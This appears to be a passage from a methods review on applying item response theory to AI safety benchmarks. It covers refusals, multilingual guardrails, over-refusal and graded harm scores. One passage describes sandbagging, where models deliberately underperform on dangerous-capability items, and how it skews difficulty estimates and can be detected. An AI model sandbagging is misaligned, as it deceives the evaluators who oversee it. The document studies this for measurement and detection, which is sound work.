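Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, came closer to testing across time, using right-or-wrong scores. They calibrated six datasets on results from more than 4,000 models each and divided each dataset into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. They then tested Qwen3 models that were not in the calibration. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest, so the broad order of difficulty carried over. But each group contained between about 75 and 1,200 items, and average accuracy over that many items can fall steadily even if many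 individual difficulties have changed by a logit or more. Zheng and Yang also cite a 2026 Stanford course project by Keao Xu on how item parameters change across model generations, but classify it as having no held-out validation.

Even a small validation could show how much difficulties typically drift. If ten new models answer each item once, the standard error for a shift in one item's threshold is about 0.7 logits, so the validation could not confirm most individual changes. Across 50 items, sampling error alone would give the estimated shifts a variance of about 0.5. True shifts with a standard deviation of 0.5 would raise the variance to 0.75, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. Ten older models left out of the calibration would provide a fair baseline, because individual models in any generation have their own strengths and gaps.

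The evaluator can then include the drift in the uncertainty of each difficulty. If the original standard error is 0.3 logits and the typical drift is 0.5, the standard error for a new model's population is about 0.58. Adding more models to the old panel would reduce the original standard error but not the drift.

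## Difficulty in safety evaluations

Safety evaluations include two kinds of test, and difficulty means something different in each. A dangerous-capability test measures what an AI model can do, such as answer questions that would help someone build a weapon. An item on this kind of test is harder, in the usual sense, if it takes more knowledge or skill. A behavioral test measures what a model tends to do, such as comply with harmful requests. A behavioral item is harder if it draws out the unwanted behavior more strongly.

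*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) scores safe answers 1 and unsafe answers 0. "Ability" is then a model's tendency to answer safely, and an item is difficult if even fairly safe models tend to answer it unsafely. A request for a phishing email could therefore have a high difficulty if most models comply, even though writing one takes little skill.

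The direction of scoring matters most for WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. A correct answer would count as a pass in a capability test, but Spagliardi and colleagues count it as unsafe, which reverses the sign of every ability and difficulty. A question with a difficulty of 2 as a test of knowledge has a difficulty of −2 as a test of safety, and a model that knows nothing about biology can pass the safety test. Evaluators who publish difficulties for a safety test should state which outcome counts as a pass.

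### How refusals make capability items look harder

A model that refuses a dangerous-capability item may still know the answer. Suppose 20 models of ability 0 take an item with graded response thresholds of −1 and 1 and a discrimination of 1. Half of them refuse, and the evaluator scores each refusal as incorrect:

| | All 20 models answer | Half refuse |
|---|---|---|
| At least partially correct | 73% | 37% |
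| Fully correct | 27% | 13% |
| Estimated lower threshold | −1.0 | 0.55 |
| Estimated upper threshold | 1.0 | 1.86 |

The refusals raise the lower threshold by about 1.5 logits and the upper one by about 0.9, so subtracting the same number from both can't correct them. Also, if half the panel always refuses, the pass rate can't exceed 50%, so even a trivial item gets a difficulty of at least 0.

If the stronger models are the ones that refuse, the weaker models pass more often and the item's discrimination becomes negative. Land and Bikel used negative discrimination to find wrong answer keys, so an evaluator who sees it should check for refusals before blaming the key. Treating refusals as missing has the problems described earlier. Where developers allow it, a better solution is to pretest the items on versions of the models without refusal training.

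Deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) is harder to correct because the answers look like ordinary mistakes. Suppose each of 20 models could pass a pass-or-fail item 73% of the time, but four fail it on purpose. The pass rate drops to 58%, and the estimated difficulty rises from −1 to about −0.34. On a graded item, a model could also leave out one key step to earn only partial credit, which would raise only the upper threshold.

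If a model underperforms equally on every item, its estimated ability falls and the item difficulties may hardly change. If it underperforms only on the dangerous items, those items look harder than the harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that unusual response patterns and changes from a model's earlier results can reveal much of this underperformance, at least when a prompt induced it.

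### Why one safety scale is unsound

Behavioral tests have a different problem, because "safety" covers several tendencies that can conflict. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate 2PL to each of their eight safety benchmarks, giving each model eight abilities. They then used factor analysis on the 134 of their 192 models with complete scores to find which abilities vary together.

Three factors explained 77% of the variance between the models' abilities, compared with 47% for one factor and 69% for two:

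| Factor | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (harmful requests), with OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful) at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

Models that did well on HarmBench also did well on SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89. But both benchmarks had correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, where models pass by answering harmless requests, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B showed the same conflict in Wang and colleagues' panel.

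Suppose a strict model passes 73% of harmful-request items and 27% of harmless-request items, and a lenient model does the reverse. Both kinds of item then have a 50% pass rate, and both models average 50%. On a single scale that treats stricter models as safer, the harmless-request items need a negative discrimination, because models higher on the scale fail them more often. Software that allows only positive discriminations will push these items' discriminations toward zero, which makes their difficulty estimates meaningless.

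Reversing the scores on OR-Bench-Hard would put it on the same scale as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, with higher scores meaning stricter refusal. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined the three benchmarks this way, the ranking from 25 adaptively chosen items had a correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking, up from 0.79 without the reversal. However, a model that refuses everything would rank first on this scale. Truthfulness can't be measured on the same scale, even with its scores reversed, because its correlation with refusal strictness was only 0.01.

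The evidence for exactly three factors is weaker. Some statistical criteria favored two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. The factors also correspond to how the benchmarks score answers. Only AdvBench and Health-ORSC search for set phrases, while all four refusal-strictness benchmarks use language models as graders, so part of what looks like a separate tendency could come from the grading. The conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is harder to attribute to grading, since language models graded both.

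### How short a safety test can be

Once each scale measures one tendency, evaluators can use item difficulties to shorten the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed test of 25 items for each factor and compared it with random sets of 25 items on models left out of the calibration. Compared with the random sets, the fixed tests raised the rank correlation with the full results from 0.90 to 0.94 for refusal strictness and from 0.67 to 0.83 for truthfulness, but only from 0.87 to 0.89 for contextual harm.

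Spagliardi and colleagues applied Fluid Benchmarking, the adaptive method of Hofmann and colleagues, to six safety benchmarks. They calibrated the items on 19 to 72 models, depending on the benchmark, and tested the method on ten others, repeating this with many random splits. The table shows how many items the adaptive test needed to reach a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the full benchmark, and how well the same number of random items did.

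| Benchmark | All items | Items used | Adaptive items | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The adaptive method needs only six items for a rough ranking on AIR-Bench, but on HarmBench random items did just as well. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, the adaptive method never reached 0.90, while about 556 random items were enough to do so. Only 19 models were available to calibrate SafetyBench's 11,435 items, so many of the highest discrimination estimates were probably high by chance.

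Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had more success on HarmBench, where ten adaptive items predicted the full score better than ten random ones. They used a larger panel and judged the tests mainly by score error rather than ranking error. But adaptive selection's advantage also shrank quickly. With 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

Spagliardi and colleagues also report that IRT separates models that look equally safe. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 hostile conversations, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread comes from the logit scale, which stretches small differences near 100%. Safe-answer rates of 95.7% and 99.9% are 3.8 logits apart even without an IRT model. At 99.9%, one more unsafe answer lowers the log-odds by about 0.7, so differences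 between the safest models are very uncertain.

Spagliardi and colleagues describe their item parameters as specific to the models they tested, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expect future models to need their own calibration.

### Safety items that measure reasoning

An item can also be hard for reasons that have little to do with safety. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, looked for this in right-or-wrong results from 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for reasoning and ten for safety. It fits an IRT model with several abilities, without using information about what each benchmark is meant to measure. The two main abilities it found were general reasoning and safety.

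Most tests of harmful requests mainly tracked the safety dimension, but scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety. In one BBQ question, a grandson and grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who is who as well as avoid a stereotype about age. A model can fail this item because it loses track of the story. If the next generation of models reasons better, the item will get easier even if their biases stay the same.

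WMDP scores had a correlation of −0.89 with reasoning and no significant correlation with safety, as one would expect when not knowing the answer counts as a pass. The scores can still be useful evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, but they shouldn't go on the same difficulty scale as tests of whether models refuse.

Ai2 also found differences within benchmarks. WildJailbreak's harmful prompts were related to safety, while its harmless prompts were more closely related to reasoning. HarmBench's copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, were much less related to safety than its other questions. Evaluators should therefore check whether groups of items measure the same thing before calibrating a whole benchmark on one scale.

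Ai2 found one safety dimension and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found at least two, but the results don't conflict because the number of dimensions depends on which tests the analysis includes. In Ai2's mix of tests, the largest difference was between reasoning and safety. All 100 models in the panel came out by March 2025, so the reasoning demands that limited them may no longer matter for current models.

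### Separating a model's general level from its shift in a language

Even on a test made up entirely of harmful requests, an unsafe answer can have several causes. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separate them for MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages. They extend the 2PL as follows:

log-odds of a safe answer = discrimination × (general level + model's language shift − prompt difficulty − language difficulty − prompt's language gap)

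A model's general level is how safe it is in English, and its language shift is how much safer or less safe it is in another language. The language difficulty applies to every model and prompt in that language. The last term accounts for a prompt that is unusually hard in one language, a form of differential item functioning (DIF).

Suppose a model has a general level of 1 and a prompt has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The model answers safely 73% of the time in English. In Swahili, the model's shift is −0.5, the language difficulty is 0.3 and the prompt's gap is 0.8. The log-odds fall from 1 to −0.6, and the model answers safely 35% of the time. Half of the fall in log-odds comes from this one prompt's gap, which a plain failure rate would not show.

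The data alone can't separate all these terms, just as they can't separate item difficulty from grader strictness. Zhang, Patel and colleagues therefore use priors that keep most of the terms small, along with 40 anchor prompts that behave similarly across languages.

They collected ten answers per prompt from 61 configurations of 16 models, for a total of about 1.9 million answers. English was the least safe language for 22 configurations, including all 16 Grok configurations. When they counted only one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models. The pattern also appeared on a second dataset, though with a different mix of models.

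A model could seem safer in Bengali than in English because it didn't understand the request. This reverses the refusal problem in capability tests, because a lack of ability looks like good behavior. Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked the Grok answers and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of them. Correcting for these changed the failure rate by less than one percentage point, so incomprehension doesn't explain the result.

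The prompt-specific gaps also exposed faulty items. One translation had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", which models have no reason to refuse. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps. Some other prompts had accurate translations but referred to things unfamiliar in the other culture.

On MultiJail, models that refused requests involving one type of harm usually refused the others, so a single safety dimension fitted fairly well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found several factors, but the two results are compatible because MultiJail was meant to contain only harmful requests and does not test truthfulness or excessive refusal.

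The calibration was less useful for new model families than for new languages. When the researchers left out a language, the fitted model predicted safe answers well, with an AUC of 0.875. When they left out a family, its AUC was 0.834, lower than the 0.863 they got by using the other families' average on the same prompt and language.

### When a tendency can be too weak or too strong

In all the models so far, more of the measured trait always helps or always hurts. This fits clearly harmful requests, where greater strictness always makes a safe answer more likely, but not requests where both too much and too little strictness lead to bad answers. For example, when someone asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, a good answer lists what to keep apart. An overly cautious AI refuses to answer, and a careless one gives instructions for producing a toxic gas.

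*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* gives each item a lower and an upper limit instead of one difficulty. Its researchers call the tendencies propensities. In one of their examples, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best if the goal is to earn the most on average. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. The chance of a correct choice is:

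P(correct) = A × P(above the lower limit) × P(below the upper limit)

Each of the last two terms is an ordinary 2PL curve, one rising with the tendency and the other falling. The factor A scales the peak to 100%, and the researchers make the curves steeper when the limits are close together. With limits of −2 and 2 and a basic discrimination of 1, the equation gives these probabilities:

| Tendency | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
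|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct choice | 4% | 54% | 100% | 54% | 4% |

A curve that only rises cannot match this row. If a panel has one model at each of the five positions, the best-fitting 2PL curve is a flat line at 43%, with zero discrimination and no usable difficulty. If the panel has models only at −4, −2 and 0, a rising curve fits well but predicts that a model at 4 will almost always choose correctly, when the true figure is 4%. Moving the upper limit to infinity removes the falling part, so the ordinary 2PL is a special case of this model.

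The researchers had GPT-4.1 set the limits by applying a written rubric to each item, rather than estimating them from a panel's answers. They then used system prompts to push 12 models toward seven levels of four tendencies: preferring red or blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge. Each item had three options, and the researchers scored the model's choice as correct or incorrect. The correlation between the estimated tendency and the prompted level was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, but for introversion it was that high in only four of the 12 models.

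Adding tendencies to capability ratings also slightly improved predictions of which items a model would get right. On six benchmarks not designed to test these tendencies, the average AUC rose by 0.019 for benchmarks left out of training and by 0.0015 for familiar ones. The two-sided curve makes good sense in theory, but these results don't yet show large practical gains from using it.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 28 tendencies, including cooperativeness, need for power and Machiavellianism. It provides a rubric for each tendency and 8,376 multiple-choice items in total, all written by GPT-4o. Each item tests for either too little or too much of a tendency. For example, one cooperativeness item might catch models that refuse to share any data, while another catches those that take on so much of a partner's work that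 they crash. As cooperativeness rises, the chance of a correct answer rises on the first item and falls on the second, so an evaluator needs both kinds of item to find a model with a suitable level.

A second AI model then set each item's limits without seeing the intended ones. It matched both limits exactly on 30.5% of the items and came within one level on 83.2%, but one level is a large error on a seven-level scale. It matched exactly on less than 10% of the items meant to separate a neutral model from a slightly biased one. Romero and colleagues haven't yet used the battery to estimate any AI system's tendencies, so its limits are best treated as predictions until they are tested on real answers.

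### What graded harm scores would add

None of these studies bases its main results on graded harm scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, Ai2 and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* used binary outcomes. Spagliardi and colleagues had graded judgments for some benchmarks but counted only the safest category as a pass. Zhang, Patel and colleagues scored answers from 1 to 5 and counted 4 and 5 as safe. An answer that declines but adds some general information could therefore pass under one rule and fail under the other, which would change the item's difficulty.

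Graded scores would show how serious the failures are. Suppose 100 models of ability 0 answer two harmful requests:

| | Refusals | Vague help | Full instructions | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 90 | 8 | 2 | −3.89 | −2.20 |
| Item B | 90 | 2 | 8 | −2.44 | −2.20 |

If only a refusal counts as safe, both items have a difficulty of −2.20. The lower threshold shows that item B draws out full instructions much more often. However, the two lower thresholds are based on two and eight answers, and their difference of 1.45 logits has a standard error of about 0.8. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, likewise notes that every extra threshold relies on the same small pool of models.

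Zhang, Patel and colleagues tried the graded response model on their 1-to-5 scores. Most answers fell at one extreme or the other, and the ranking of models hardly changed. That supports using two categories for ranking, but severity can still matter. If one item in a thousand elicits complete instructions for serious harm, an evaluator will want to know which one, even if it doesn't affect the ranking.

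Harm scores also mix willingness with skill. Suppose two models each comply with half of all harmful requests, but the weaker one gives complete instructions in 20% of those cases and the stronger one in 80%. The weaker model then produces full harm in 10% of all its answers and the stronger one in 40%, although they are equally willing. The grading prompt in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the same lowest grade to an answer that refuses and one that tries to help but fails. The rubric in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) has a separate grade for answers that essentially refuse but leak a minor detail, though its middle grade can still reflect either reluctance or lack of skill.

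Recording compliance and usefulness separately, as with other refusals, avoids this mixture. The result resembles the sequential model that Penfield describes, except that it needs a separate ability for each stage, first the tendency to comply and then the skill to help.

Some harm scores include the seriousness of the request as well. *SciHazard* (2026) uses this formula for scientific risks:

harm score = severity of the request × refusal indicator × (practical detail + new risk) / 8

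The score is the severity of the request (1 to 5) times a refusal indicator (0 for a refusal, 1 otherwise) times the sum of two ratings of the answer (1 to 4 each), divided by 8. A barely useful answer to a request of severity 5 scores 5 × 2 / 8 = 1.25, and a much more useful answer to a request of severity 2, with ratings that add up to 5, gets the same score. The formula would be a poor basis for item difficulty, because the same behavior gets different scores on items of different severity, though it may be reasonable for summarizing risk. An evaluator can calibrate the ratings of the answer first and apply the severity weights afterwards.

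In medicine, doing too little can be as harmful as doing too much. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) counts both the inappropriate actions a model recommends and the appropriate ones it omits, and rates the severity of each. A model that always refuses would avoid harmful recommendations but omit every appropriate action. Calibrating difficulty separately for the two types of error would distinguish items that lead models to give reckless advice from items that make them too cautious to help.

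Harm scores also depend on the grader. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) had several AI graders score medical answers on the same harm scale from 0 to 1, and they used it very differently. Gemma3-27B was the strictest on all three datasets. Harm scores therefore need the same correction for strictness as other graded answers, but a strict grader of harm gives higher scores rather than lower ones.
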